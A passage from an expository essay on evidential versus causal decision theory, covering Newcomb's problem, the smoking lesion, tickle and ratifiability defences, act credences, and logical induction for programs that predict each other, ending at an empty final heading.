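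Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this reply. They suggested that the outputs could be independent on each run, while the chances vary between runs in a way that produces the observed frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's result already allows for such variation. If every run obeys Bell's limit, so does the average, provided the runs at each setting are a fair sample.

This answer is strong against the hypothesis that the correlation has no cause. It is weaker if the particles' state is correlated with the settings, because the runs are then not a fair sample. Koberinski and colleagues object to Ahmed and Caulton's model of that case on other grounds. In that case, a bettor who chooses the settings would be much like the agent in Newcomb's problem, with the particles in place of the predictor. And if CDT can use any lawlike correlation, a two-boxer has to explain why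 it can't use one between choices and predictions. Koberinski and colleagues say that CDT still recommends both boxes in the personality-test case, because leaving the $50 would not raise the chance that the $1,000 is there.

Neither side disputes the frequencies. They disagree about whether CDT permits an agent to use them.

### Whether causal beliefs are more objective

Causal decision theorists usually take causes to be facts that hold whatever anyone believes, so CDT may seem to rest on something firmer than EDT's conditional credences. Price rejects this contrast. He holds that B depends causally on A if an expert agent, deciding whether to bring about A, would give B a different credence conditional on A than it would otherwise. He compares this with Lewis's view of chance, on which something is a chance partly because it should guide credence.

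If this is right, the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem do depend causally on the agent's choice, and CDT recommends taking one box. Price also allows people to keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but only if they accept exceptions to CDT, as Lewis accepted exceptions to the Principal Principle. On Price's account, the credences that matter are those of an expert who has the relevant evidence and judges well what it supports, so the agent can't believe whatever it likes about causes.

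Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, defend the account with an example from Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem.

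A causal decision theorist who says the tuppence is wasted needs a test of whether saying "Click!" affects what is in the envelope. If the test is that causes never come after their effects, Price and Liu ask why a rule about time should always determine what it is rational to do. If the test is whether it is rational to say "Click!", causal decision theory cannot settle the case, because one would have to know what is rational before applying the theory.

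Objectivists answer that the man would have found no bill in that envelope even if he had kept quiet, and would have been tuppence richer. Price quotes the decision theorist James Joyce, who similarly argues that a one-boxer who wins the million would have had it anyway, so her choice cost her $1,000. Price denies that she would have had it anyway. Lewis thought the two sides had reached a deadlock. Price thinks the deadlock is worse for causal decision theorists, because they owe an explanation of why causes, as they understand them, should guide choice.

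Objectivists can also appeal to the experiment MacDermott and colleagues describe. If someone used a method the predictor could not foresee to assign people to take one box or two, the million would turn up about equally often in both groups. That result would not depend on anyone's conditional credences, and it is what CDT assumes.

Price would randomise which decision theory people follow, not their individual acts. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT would still end up richer, provided the predictor could tell which theory they followed. In the smoking case they would have no such advantage, because people assigned to EDT would have the gene as often as people assigned to CDT. Price concludes that a rational agent should act on the correlation in Newcomb's problem, but that in the smoking case the agent's choice is not evidence about the gene. The two sides could agree on the results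 of randomising theories and of randomising acts, and still disagree about which experiment is relevant to a person making a choice.

### Treating an act as an intervention

The experiment with assigned acts is relevant if choosing is like intervening in the world from outside. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that an agent can use the EDT formula and still get CDT's recommendations if it treats its act as an intervention, meaning a cause of its behaviour that nothing else in the situation influences. They relied on the Causal Markov Condition, which implies that two things are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the probabilities are conditional on information about a common effect. An intervention would then be independent of the predictor's guess, so the agent would take both boxes.

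Stern's *The Chances of Choices* shows that this does not always work. One difficulty is exotic evidence, meaning evidence about something the agent's choice influences. In his example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could be the cause, and the baby is more likely to survive if the cause is smoking. CDT advises her not to smoke, because she would find smoking slightly unpleasant and it can't change the baby's genes.

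Suppose the condition affects 10% of babies and always makes them underweight, smoking makes half of the other babies underweight, and nothing else causes low weight. Given the oracle's news, her credence that her baby has the condition is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18, if she smokes, and 1 if she doesn't. So smoking is good news about the baby's genes even if her choice is an intervention, and the EDT formula may recommend it.

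Stern also gives an example without an oracle. Two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, and both treat the two events as independent. One gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the other gives each a chance of 0.4. An agent knows that one meteorologist is right and thinks they are equally likely to be the one, so its credence in bad air is 0.6. If it then sees rain in New Orleans, its credence in the 0.8 forecast rises to 2/3, and its credence in bad air rises to about 0.67. If it sees no rain, its credence in bad air falls to 0.5. The weather in one city has no effect on the weather in the other, and neither forecast contains a correlation. The correlation exists only in the agent's credences and would disappear if the agent learned which forecast is right.

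An agent's own choice can be correlated with other things in the same way, if the agent is unsure how likely it was to choose as it did. Stern shows that the correlation does not arise if each option has the same chance under every hypothesis the agent considers. Being certain of the options' chances is enough in ordinary cases, but not in the oracle case. There he considers a stronger condition, that a choice is genuine only if all the options have equal chances. The oracle's news would make smoking more likely than not smoking, so under this condition the woman would have no genuine choice. Stern leaves open whether real choices meet the condition, and says that doubts about it could be the start of an argument against CDT's recommendations.

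### How far a long record settles the credences

A record of many people making each choice can bring very different credences close together. Suppose one agent begins with a credence of 0.9 that the personality tester puts $1,000 in the box for a one-boxer, and another begins with 0.1. Both begin with a credence of 0.5 for a two-boxer. Each agent gives each initial credence as much weight as ten observed cases. After seeing all 1,000 subjects, the agents have credences of about 0.61 and 0.59 for a one-boxer, and both have about 0.40 for a two-boxer, so under EDT both take one box.

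If the two agents use only the 100 subjects who had studied decision theory, their credences for one-boxers are about 0.58 and 0.45, and their credences for two-boxers are both still 0.5. The difference is 0.08 for the first agent, who takes one box because it exceeds the threshold of 0.05, and −0.05 for the second, who takes both. More subjects of the same kind would bring their credences closer together, although the agents could still disagree about which group to use. But if none of the subjects had taken one box, the agents' credences for one-boxers would still be 0.9 and 0.1, however many two-boxers they had seen.

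## What the agent believes about its own motives and choice

An agent that takes its conditional credences from other people's records usually knows something about itself that the records leave out, which may include what it wants and how strongly. In some problems, this knowledge removes the correlation between its act and the thing it cares about.

### The smoking lesion

In another version of the smoking example, a brain lesion takes the place of the gene. It causes cancer and also gives people a desire to smoke. Suppose that 30% of people have the desire. Of these, 70% smoke and 80% have the lesion. Of the people without the desire, 10% smoke and 10% have the lesion. Within each of these two groups, smokers and non-smokers have the lesion equally often. For 1,000 people, the numbers are:

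| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to smoke | 210 | 168 | 90 | 72 |
| No desire to smoke | 70 | 7 | 630 | 63 |
| Everyone | 280 | 175 | 720 | 135 |

An agent that doesn't know whether it has the desire has to use the bottom row. Its credence that it has the lesion is 175/280, or 0.625, if it smokes and 135/720, or 0.1875, if it doesn't. Smoking is again worth 1 and cancer −100, and the lesion always leads to cancer. Under EDT, the expected value of smoking is −61.5 and that of not smoking is −18.75, so the agent doesn't smoke.

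An agent that knows it has the desire can use the top row, where its credence that it has the lesion is 0.8 whether or not it smokes. Smoking is now worth −79 and not smoking −80, so the agent smokes, as CDT recommends. Knowing about the desire screens off the lesion from the act, because the desire accounts for the correlation between them. Learning of the desire raised the agent's credence that it has the lesion, but smoking would not raise it further.

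### From tickles to metatickles

Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. The agent can tell from the tickle what is in the box, so its choice gives it no further evidence, and under EDT it takes both boxes.

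Agents rarely get such a convenient signal. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which serves the same purpose. A proposition that describes those beliefs and desires is called a metatickle. Eells assumed that the act and the state of the world have a common cause, and that this cause can influence a rational agent's act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. He also assumed that the agent believes this and knows what its beliefs and desires are.

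Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let T be the metatickle, C the common cause and A the act. Since C works only through the beliefs and desires that T describes, it makes no further difference to the act once T is given:

Cr(A given T and C) = Cr(A given T and not C).

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so the act is no evidence about C either:

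Cr(C given T and A) = Cr(C given T and not A).

If the state S is correlated with the act only because of C, then Cr(S given T and A) = Cr(S given T), so the weights in the EDT formula are the same for every act, as they are in CDT. The agent therefore takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The argument fails if the common cause has even a modest influence on smoking that bypasses the desire. Suppose that, among the 300 people with the desire, 75% of those with the lesion smoke and 50% of those without it do. The group's overall smoking rate is still 70%, but 180 of the 210 smokers (86%) have the lesion, compared with 60 of the 90 non-smokers (67%). An EDT agent that knows it has the desire will therefore not smoke, because its credence in the lesion would be 0.19 higher if it smoked than if it didn't, and the threshold at these stakes is 0.01.

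The agent also has to know its desires very well. With the original figures, if it is 99% sure that it has the desire, smoking still raises its credence in the lesion by about 0.02, which is enough to stop it from smoking. It would have to be about 99.5% sure before EDT recommended smoking.

Eells also had to rule out the possibility that the common cause affects the choice by changing the agent's decision rule. He assumed that a rational agent would attribute its rationality to its training and general makeup, and would consider any influence of the common cause on that rationality too small to matter.

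### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey defended a version of the argument that doesn't mention common causes. In 1981 he wrote that an agent acts on the credences and desires it has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those it started with. At the start, its act may be evidence about the other prisoner. By the end, the agent knows what it has decided and will learn almost nothing more from performing the act.

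Jeffrey turned this into a rule to make only ratifiable decisions, which he summarised as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) defines an act *a* as ratifiable if, conditional on a decision to do *a*, the expected value of doing *a* is at least as high as that of any alternative. The definition separates deciding from doing, since a person can decide to do something and then fail to follow through.

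Sobel's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each prisoner gets four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Each prisoner is nearly certain that both will choose alike, so plain EDT recommends silence (worth about −1) over confessing (worth about −4).

Suppose a prisoner has decided to stay silent and is nearly certain that the other will too. If a last-minute slip on his part would be no evidence of what the other prisoner will do, then confessing after all is worth about 0 and staying silent about −1, so silence is not ratifiable. If he has decided to confess, he is nearly certain that the other will confess, so confessing is worth about −4 and silence about −10, which makes confessing the only ratifiable option.

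This result depends on the assumption about slips. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever makes one prisoner fail to carry out his decision is likely to affect the other in the same way. If a prisoner decides to confess but stays silent, his silence is then a sign that the other will also end up silent. Given a decision to confess, silence is therefore worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought confessing was right, and by 1983 he had accepted that ratifiability could not handle every such case.

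Sobel finds the variant hard to believe. The slips he has in mind are strokes and doses of truth serum, which are unlikely to affect both prisoners together. The variant is more believable for two copies of a program, since a bug that makes one copy do something other than what it decided will also be in the other.

His own objection is an example he calls the popcorn problem. A cinemagoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the screen flashes a message whenever there is popcorn, too quickly for anyone to notice, and that she will go to the lobby if and only if the message influences her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Suppose her credence in popcorn is 0.05 overall, 0.9 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn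 and 0 if there isn't. Under EDT, going has an expected value of 8 and staying −0.05, so EDT recommends going. CDT recommends staying, because it gives going an expected value of −9 and staying −0.25.

If she deliberates by EDT, going looks better from the start. She becomes more confident that she will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. If self-knowledge then removes the correlation between going and popcorn, as Eells expected, she may be left with a credence of about 0.9 in popcorn whatever she does, which makes going worth 8 and staying −4.5. She then goes to the counter and finds no popcorn. Sobel argues that ratifiability gives the same advice, because if she had decided to stay and then found herself going, she would take that as a sign that the message had influenced her.

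A defender of Eells could reply that the agent should notice where her inclination came from. If it came from a calculation rather than a message on the screen, it isn't evidence that there is popcorn. But then she has to know what caused her inclinations as well as what they are. Sobel accepts that if deliberation did remove the correlation, EDT would agree with CDT wherever the rational act dominates, as in Newcomb's problem. He concludes that the tickle defence fails as a general solution because it can give the wrong answer in problems like the popcorn case, where neither act dominates.

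### Deliberation as a process

Eells and Jeffrey both relied on what an agent knows at the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms modeled how the agent might reach that point. Let x be the agent's credence that it will take both boxes. In his model, x rises when taking both has the higher expected value under EDT, falls when taking one does, and stays constant when the two are equal.

If deliberation doesn't change the agent's conditional credences, the agent becomes increasingly certain that it will take one box. Skyrms instead incorporated Eells's idea by assuming that the gap between the agent's credence in the million given one-boxing and its credence given two-boxing shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

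One formula that fits this assumption sets the gap at 3.2 × x × (1 − x). The gap is then 0.8 when the agent is undecided, the same as with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. With the usual sums of money, one-boxing is better when the gap is above 0.001. An agent that starts undecided therefore moves towards one-boxing, which shrinks the gap. When the agent is about 99.97% sure of taking one box, the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts have equal value, and deliberation stops. If the agent became any surer, two-boxing would look better and it would move back. Only an agent that began more than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes would end up certain of doing so.

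Skyrms found that self-knowledge of this kind leaves most EDT agents undecided, though close to one-boxing. Eells replied in 1984 that an agent under pressure to act would not remain undecided. Huttegger objects that EDT does not include a sense of urgency, so adding one amounts to a new theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead the agent to two-box.

He changes Skyrms's other assumption. In his model the conditional credences approach each other as deliberation goes on, however sure the agent is of what it will do, and once they are equal they stay equal. If the gap between them starts at 0.8 and halves at each stage, the agent leans towards taking one box for the first nine stages. At the tenth the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act, and the agent starts leaning towards it and eventually becomes certain of taking both boxes. In the earlier case where giving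 costs $1 and is worth $10 to the other agent, the threshold is 0.1, so the agent would start leaning towards not giving after four stages.

Skyrms's agent stops at the point where the two acts are equally good, but Huttegger's carries on, because it may have more to learn about itself as long as its act is still correlated with the contents of the box. Huttegger adds that even if the agent does pause there, any slight further weakening of the correlation makes it favour taking both boxes.

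The model's result depends mainly on the assumption about the conditional credences. Once they are equal, the EDT and CDT formulas give the same values in Newcomb's problem, so the agent takes both boxes. Huttegger has shown that Skyrms's agent gets stuck because its self-knowledge depends on its being nearly certain of its act, but not that thinking about one's own motives will make the two credences equal. He accepts that it sometimes won't.

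Khan uses a problem called Death in Damascus to examine what else the model has to assume. Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and he is good at predicting where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of 1.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Neither act dominates. Plain EDT recommends staying, since Tereza expects to meet Death in either city and staying saves the fare. Under CDT, leaning towards either act makes the other look better. Joyce developed a version of CDT in which Tereza uses a chance device that makes her flee slightly less than half the time.

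Under EDT, staying and fleeing are equally good when two of Tereza's credences add up to 0.9: her credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and her credence that he is there if she flees. Khan supposes that deliberation moves these credences towards each other by equal amounts, which keeps their sum the same. If they start at 0.01 and 0.99, they meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. If they start at 0.01 and 0.85, they meet at 0.43, where staying is worth 4.3 and fleeing 4.7, so she flees. Her starting credences therefore determine which act she chooses, and the result generally disagrees with CDT.

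Other ways of bringing the credences together could produce agreement, but only if the credences changed at exactly the right speed relative to Tereza's confidence about what she will do. In Newcomb's problem, how they come together doesn't matter, because the two acts are equally good when the *difference* between the conditional credences is 0.001, and any process that removes the difference has to pass through that value. Khan concludes that Huttegger's reconciliation works for Newcomb's problem but does not extend straightforwardly to problems like Tereza's.

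### What agents cannot see in themselves

Lewis accepted that, if rationality includes self-knowledge, the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem. He thought this was little help, since a decision theory should also apply to only partly rational agents. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell exactly how strong these are. The figure of 99.5% in the smoking case suggests how little uncertainty is needed for an agent to face a Newcomb problem.

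Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, because an agent may find it just as hard to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He wants to compare the two theories at their best, and treats agents that cannot carry out a theory as a separate problem. He also borrows Robert Stalnaker's point that an agent can hardly act on its beliefs without some access to them, even if unconscious. This is a fair reply if the question is which theory is correct, but it doesn't help an actual smoker who follows EDT and cannot tell how strong the craving is.

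Huttegger takes a different objection more seriously. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how it decides than it could learn by introspection. Its act would then still be evidence about the box after it had learned all it could about its beliefs and desires, so under EDT it might still take one box. Huttegger sees nothing obviously irrational in such a belief, but he thinks it puts the agent in an odd position. He says an agent acts with integrity if its choice rests only on its credences, its values and a decision rule it accepts. He limits his reconciliation to agents that regard themselves as acting with integrity, which excludes an agent that expects hidden factors to affect its choice.

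On this view, a follower of CDT is no better off, since it too may suspect that hidden factors influence its choice. It takes both boxes only because its formula leaves out the correlation. Huttegger suggests that it may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

Exact copies are a harder problem for the tickle defence than hidden factors are. Suppose a program knows its own code, beliefs and desires, and knows that the other player is an exact copy with the same input, but has not yet worked out what it will do. It is certain that the copy will make the same choice, so d is 1. Its choice is perfect evidence about the copy's, even though it knows their common cause completely.

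Smoking is correlated with the lesion only for a smoker who doesn't know its own motives. Knowing about the desire to smoke screens off the lesion, because people with the same desire still differ in whether they smoke, for reasons unrelated to the lesion. Two exact copies of a program with the same beliefs and desires make the same choice, so a program that knows its motives can still be uncertain about both its own choice and its copy's. The correlation only requires the program to be ignorant of its decision. Once it knows its decision, it also knows its copy's, and it learns nothing more from acting.

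### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

An agent that is still making a decision can hardly know what it will decide. It is harder to say whether the agent can have an act credence, meaning a credence that it will perform an act it is still deliberating about. Skyrms's and Huttegger's models both assume that it can. Wolfgang Spohn (1977) thought that almost anyone would find it absurd for people to assign probabilities to things they can bring about as they please. Isaac Levi gave the thesis that agents cannot have act credences its usual name, "deliberation crowds out prediction."

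Levi (2007) uses a betting argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose a customer choosing between tea and coffee prefers tea, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders tea. She can buy the ticket and order tea, so she profits at any price below $10, and her fair price is $10. If credences equal fair betting rates, she is certain that she will order tea. But then coffee is no longer a real possibility for her, and she has no choice left to make. The same would hold for every decision, so an agent would regard only its best options as available, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

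Levi accepts that this doesn't make act credences incoherent. An agent could have credences about its options that differ from its betting rates, but they would play no part in calculating expected values, and he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" of deliberation.

Price reached a similar view by considering the nature of agency. He wrote in 1993 that agents treat their free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. Much earlier, Frank Ramsey held that a present choice is irrelevant to any past event for the person choosing, though others may treat it as a sign of the past. Huttegger points out that if Ramsey was right, an agent in Newcomb's problem can take both boxes under EDT without learning anything about its motives.

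Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) rejects the betting argument. A bet that gives someone a reason to order tea is a poor measure of how likely she was to order it, but in his view this shows only that credences and betting rates can differ. He proposes asking what bet she would take if it were separate from her choice of drink. Levi answers that no such separate bet exists while she is choosing the drink. If someone else were ordering for her, she could bet in the ordinary way on what she would get, but then she would not be deliberating.

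Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that a ban on act credences would do far more damage than its supporters realise. A deliberating agent is uncertain what it will do, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty. An agent with no credence about its act would also lack credences about other things. In one of his examples, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would fix his credence that he will go to Iraq, so the ban rules out both. The usual formula for conditional credence and the usual rule for learning from evidence would both have such gaps whenever anyone made a decision.

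Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she came across new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she hasn't arrived at a new one. Any reasoner that takes time to update will have gaps like this, and deliberating is one way of updating.

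Joyce defends act credences because they help explain how an agent reaches a decision. On his account, a deliberating agent becomes more or less confident that it will decide on an act as the act looks better or worse, and it has decided when it becomes certain. Because this belief tends to make itself true, the agent's evidence for it grows with its confidence. On most other subjects, becoming more confident of something because it looks better would be wishful thinking. But Joyce agrees that an act credence gives no reason for the act, and he calls it fallacious to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. He also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do.

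Liu and Price (2019) build on that last concession in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, arguing that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so for him an agent that is making up its mind has credences about its act. Ramsey, and Levi after him, reserve "belief" for states that respond to evidence, which excludes intentions. Both sides accept that an agent finds out what it will do by deciding, and that its earlier evidence about itself doesn't constrain its choice.

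Liu and Price trace this agreement to a feature of first-person thought that the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining looks at the weather, not at her own mind. In the same way, a guest whose host asks whether she will have toast this morning considers whether to have toast. If the host then asks whether she *expects* to order toast this morning, she can only hear the first question again. She could answer it as a prediction about tomorrow. (Her phone could predict this morning's order from her past ones, and anyone who counts the phone as part of her can say that she has an act credence after all.)

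The diagnosis fits Joyce well, since he gives up the use of act credences that Levi most objected to. It fits cases of weak will less well. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses a runner who is thinking about training for a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A second runner keeps all her resolutions but needs to win a place in a lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her record like a lottery, because whether she gives up is up to her. The record still matters to her deliberation, since it may persuade her to find a training partner. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not eliminate it. Agreeing on how to use the word "credence" would not settle the practical question of whether this runner should plan around the 30%.

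### Which calculations need act credences

The EDT formula uses credences conditional on acts, but not credences about the acts themselves. Alice divided 0.45, her credence that she and Bob would both cooperate, by 0.5, her credence that she would cooperate, to get a credence of 0.9 in Bob's cooperation conditional on her own. If the figures had been 0.18 and 0.2, the result would still have been 0.9, and cooperating would have had the same expected value.

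Under the ratio definition of conditional credence, the agent needs a credence above zero in each act it evaluates, because that credence is the denominator. Ramsey thought that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p, and several later philosophers have also treated conditional credence as basic. EDT doesn't need act credences on their approach. Jeffrey's system still requires them, since it assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's acts. Levi therefore rejects Jeffrey's theory but accepts one that evaluates acts by conditional credences alone, and he notes that it gives acts the same expected values as Jeffrey's.

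Levi thinks that Newcomb's problem reintroduces credences about the agent's own acts. Suppose the agent knows that people do what the predictor has predicted 95% of the time, whichever act was predicted. To work out how likely the million is if it takes one box, the agent also needs a credence that the predictor expected one-boxing. If that credence is 0.1, the probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.095/0.14, or about 0.68. But the 0.14 is the agent's credence that it will take one box. Levi concludes that the problem, described this way, is not a proper decision problem. An agent can avoid the difficulty if its evidence goes from acts to predictions, for example if it knows how often one-boxers have found the million.

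CDT can need act credences more than EDT does. Its formula uses the agent's unconditional credence in each state, and if the state is correlated with the act, that credence depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that it will perform the act. In Newcomb's problem this makes no difference, because two-boxing is better whatever the credence is. In Price's example of the coin that nearly always lands tails when the agent bets, CDT recommends heads or tails depending on how confident the agent is that it will bet. An agent with no credence about whether it would bet would have to get its unconditional credence in heads from somewhere else.

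If Levi is right, an EDT agent facing its copy has no credence about whether it will cooperate while it deliberates, but it loses nothing, because it can still be certain that the copy will make the same choice. If Joyce is right, the agent starts with a credence about its choice and ends with certainty, and the correlation guides it only until it is certain. Either way, the agent can use its choice as evidence about the copy only because it does not yet know what it will choose. The smoker's correlation is more fragile because it can disappear while the choice is still open, as soon as the smoker recognises the craving.

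## Conditional credences about actions never taken

EDT needs a credence about the other player for each act the agent could perform, including the one it will reject. The credence for the rejected act is hard to define if the agent is already sure it will reject that act, and also hard to correct if it rejects the act every time.

### Acts with a probability of zero

The ratio formula gives no credence conditional on an act with probability zero, since that would mean dividing by zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that this affects any deterministic agent in a deterministic world. An accurate enough description of the world implies which act the agent will perform, so every other act has probability zero. EDT then assigns a value to only one act, so there is nothing to compare it with. Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, counts the problem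 of conditioning on impossible events as an important argument for CDT, although he favours EDT.

Giving an action a tiny probability avoids the division by zero but causes a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain it will take the worse of two options, and believes it would take the better one only if cosmic rays had hit it. Suppose the options are $5 and $10, and repairing the damage costs $100. The agent has a credence of 0.999999 that it will take the $5, and gives the remaining 0.000001 to being hit and taking the $10. It is therefore certain that it is damaged if it takes the $10, so it values that option at −$90. It takes the $5 and never finds out that it could have had the $10 without any damage.

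Some philosophers avoid the ratio formula by treating conditional credence as basic, as Ramsey did. Another approach is to keep the formula but have the agent suppose that it has a small chance ε of performing the act by mistake. The agent then calculates the conditional credence and takes its limit as ε goes to zero.

The result depends on what the agent assumes about mistakes. Take two copies that are both sure to defect. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both cooperate is ε², and dividing by ε leaves ε, which approaches 0. If whatever causes a mistake in one copy also causes it in the other, the chance that both cooperate is ε, and the ratio is 1 however small ε becomes. So d is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, even though neither copy is going to make a mistake. Jeffrey and van Fraassen faced the same choice when they disagreed about slips between deciding and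 acting.

Soares and Fallenstein would rather replace conditional credences with logical counterfactuals, statements about what would hold if a computation had a certain output, whether or not it does. They admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of these, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that a full specification of FDT needs one.

But an agent that isn't prone to mistakes can also be unsure what it will do if it hasn't finished thinking. It can then have a credence above zero in each of its options.

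### Credences about mathematics

This is logical uncertainty, the kind Alice had about the two programs whose code she could read. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Someone who knows the program can work out the answer without observing anything new.

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable mathematical claims. If B follows from A, an agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. Every provable claim about the digits of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeys the rules must already be certain of all of them.

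Garrabrant and colleagues propose a method, called logical induction, for assigning credences to mathematical claims and improving those credences day by day. It works like a stock market in which each claim has a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's credence in the claim. A separate process slowly produces proofs, which show what some of the shares are worth. The traders are programs with fixed strategies, and each must run in polynomial time, meaning that its computation on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

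Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader that sells one share of each claim receives 30 cents per share and pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep charging that price. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, the inductor's price must settle near 10 cents in the long run. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument: if the prices fail to reflect a pattern that a polynomial-time method can find, a trader can exploit the failure. Such patterns include facts about programs. If a program only ever gives outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to this before each run finishes.

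Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to calculate such prices. For any trader, there are prices at which it would make no trades. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain by trading. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

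If Alice used a logical inductor, she would have a price for "Alice cooperates" and a price for "Alice and Bob both cooperate". Dividing the second by the first gives her credence that Bob cooperates given that she does. She can avoid dividing by zero as long as she hasn't worked out what she will do.

### Bets that nobody wins or loses

The market corrects conditional credences less well than credences about digits. A conditional credence corresponds to a bet that is called off if the condition is false. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.1 that Bob will cooperate if she does. A trader who thinks this is too low can pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if both cooperate and refunds the 10 cents if Alice defects. Alice will defect, partly because her credence is only 0.1, so the trader earns nothing by being right.

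A trader can even stop Alice from cooperating without risking anything. It bets so heavily on Bob defecting if Alice cooperates that her credence in his cooperation falls below the threshold. She defects, the trader gets its money back, and it can do the same in the next game. An agent that bases its choices on a logical inductor can therefore defect forever if such traders start out with enough money, even if its credences about statements that are eventually proved or disproved become arbitrarily accurate.

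The same problem affects other ways of learning, because an agent tests only its credences conditional on the act it performs. Suppose two observers watch Alice and Bob play 1,000 games, and both programs defect every time. Both observers end up with a credence of about 0.99 that Bob defects if Alice does. One has a credence of 0.9 that Bob would cooperate if Alice did, while the other has a credence of 0.1. They have predicted all 1,000 games equally well and may agree about every proved theorem, but one thinks d is about 0.89 and the other about 0.09.

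This is worse than an ordinary disagreement about the facts. If Bob is wrongly confident that Alice will defect, he will find out when she cooperates. The two observers will never find out which of them is right unless Alice does something different, and there may be no fact about which of them is right. We can work out what would have happened under a different law of gravity by putting that law into the equations. But nobody knows how to calculate whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if the second decimal digit of π were 9 instead of 4, because the calculation would need the same mathematics that we are supposing to be different. Someone who had seen a proof that a 9 would make the theorem false would answer no, and someone who hadn't might say 50%.

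### A commitment that nobody makes

Two agents can lose a chance to cooperate in this way without either discovering a mistake. Suppose Alice is considering committing to a strategy because she thinks it would encourage Bob to cooperate. She tries to predict his reaction using rules of thumb that have worked well with other programs. To her surprise, some features of Bob's code lead her to expect that he would react badly, so she drops the idea.

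Bob has been thinking about the same commitment. He predicts that if Alice made it, he would match it, and he is puzzled when she doesn't. They don't cooperate. Each predicted what would happen if Alice committed, but she never did, so neither has a reason to change the rules of thumb behind their prediction. The same thing could happen in their next game.

Talking may not help them. Suppose Alice sends the message "If you say coconut, I will cooperate." Bob now knows for certain that her program produces this sentence, but he still has to judge what the program would do if he said "coconut". Alice may find it obvious that her code links the sentence to cooperation, while Bob concludes from his rules of thumb that it doesn't. If he then says nothing, he never learns whether she would have cooperated.

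The predictions in these examples go untested, but they can still be right or wrong. If the commitment is a change to the code that Bob reads, someone could make the change and run Bob's program on the new version. Bob would either match the commitment or not, so either Alice or Bob was wrong, even though neither found out. It is harder to say what would make a prediction correct when we suppose only that Alice's program gives an output it doesn't in fact give, while Bob's program and everything it reads stay the same.

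### A belief that prevents its own test

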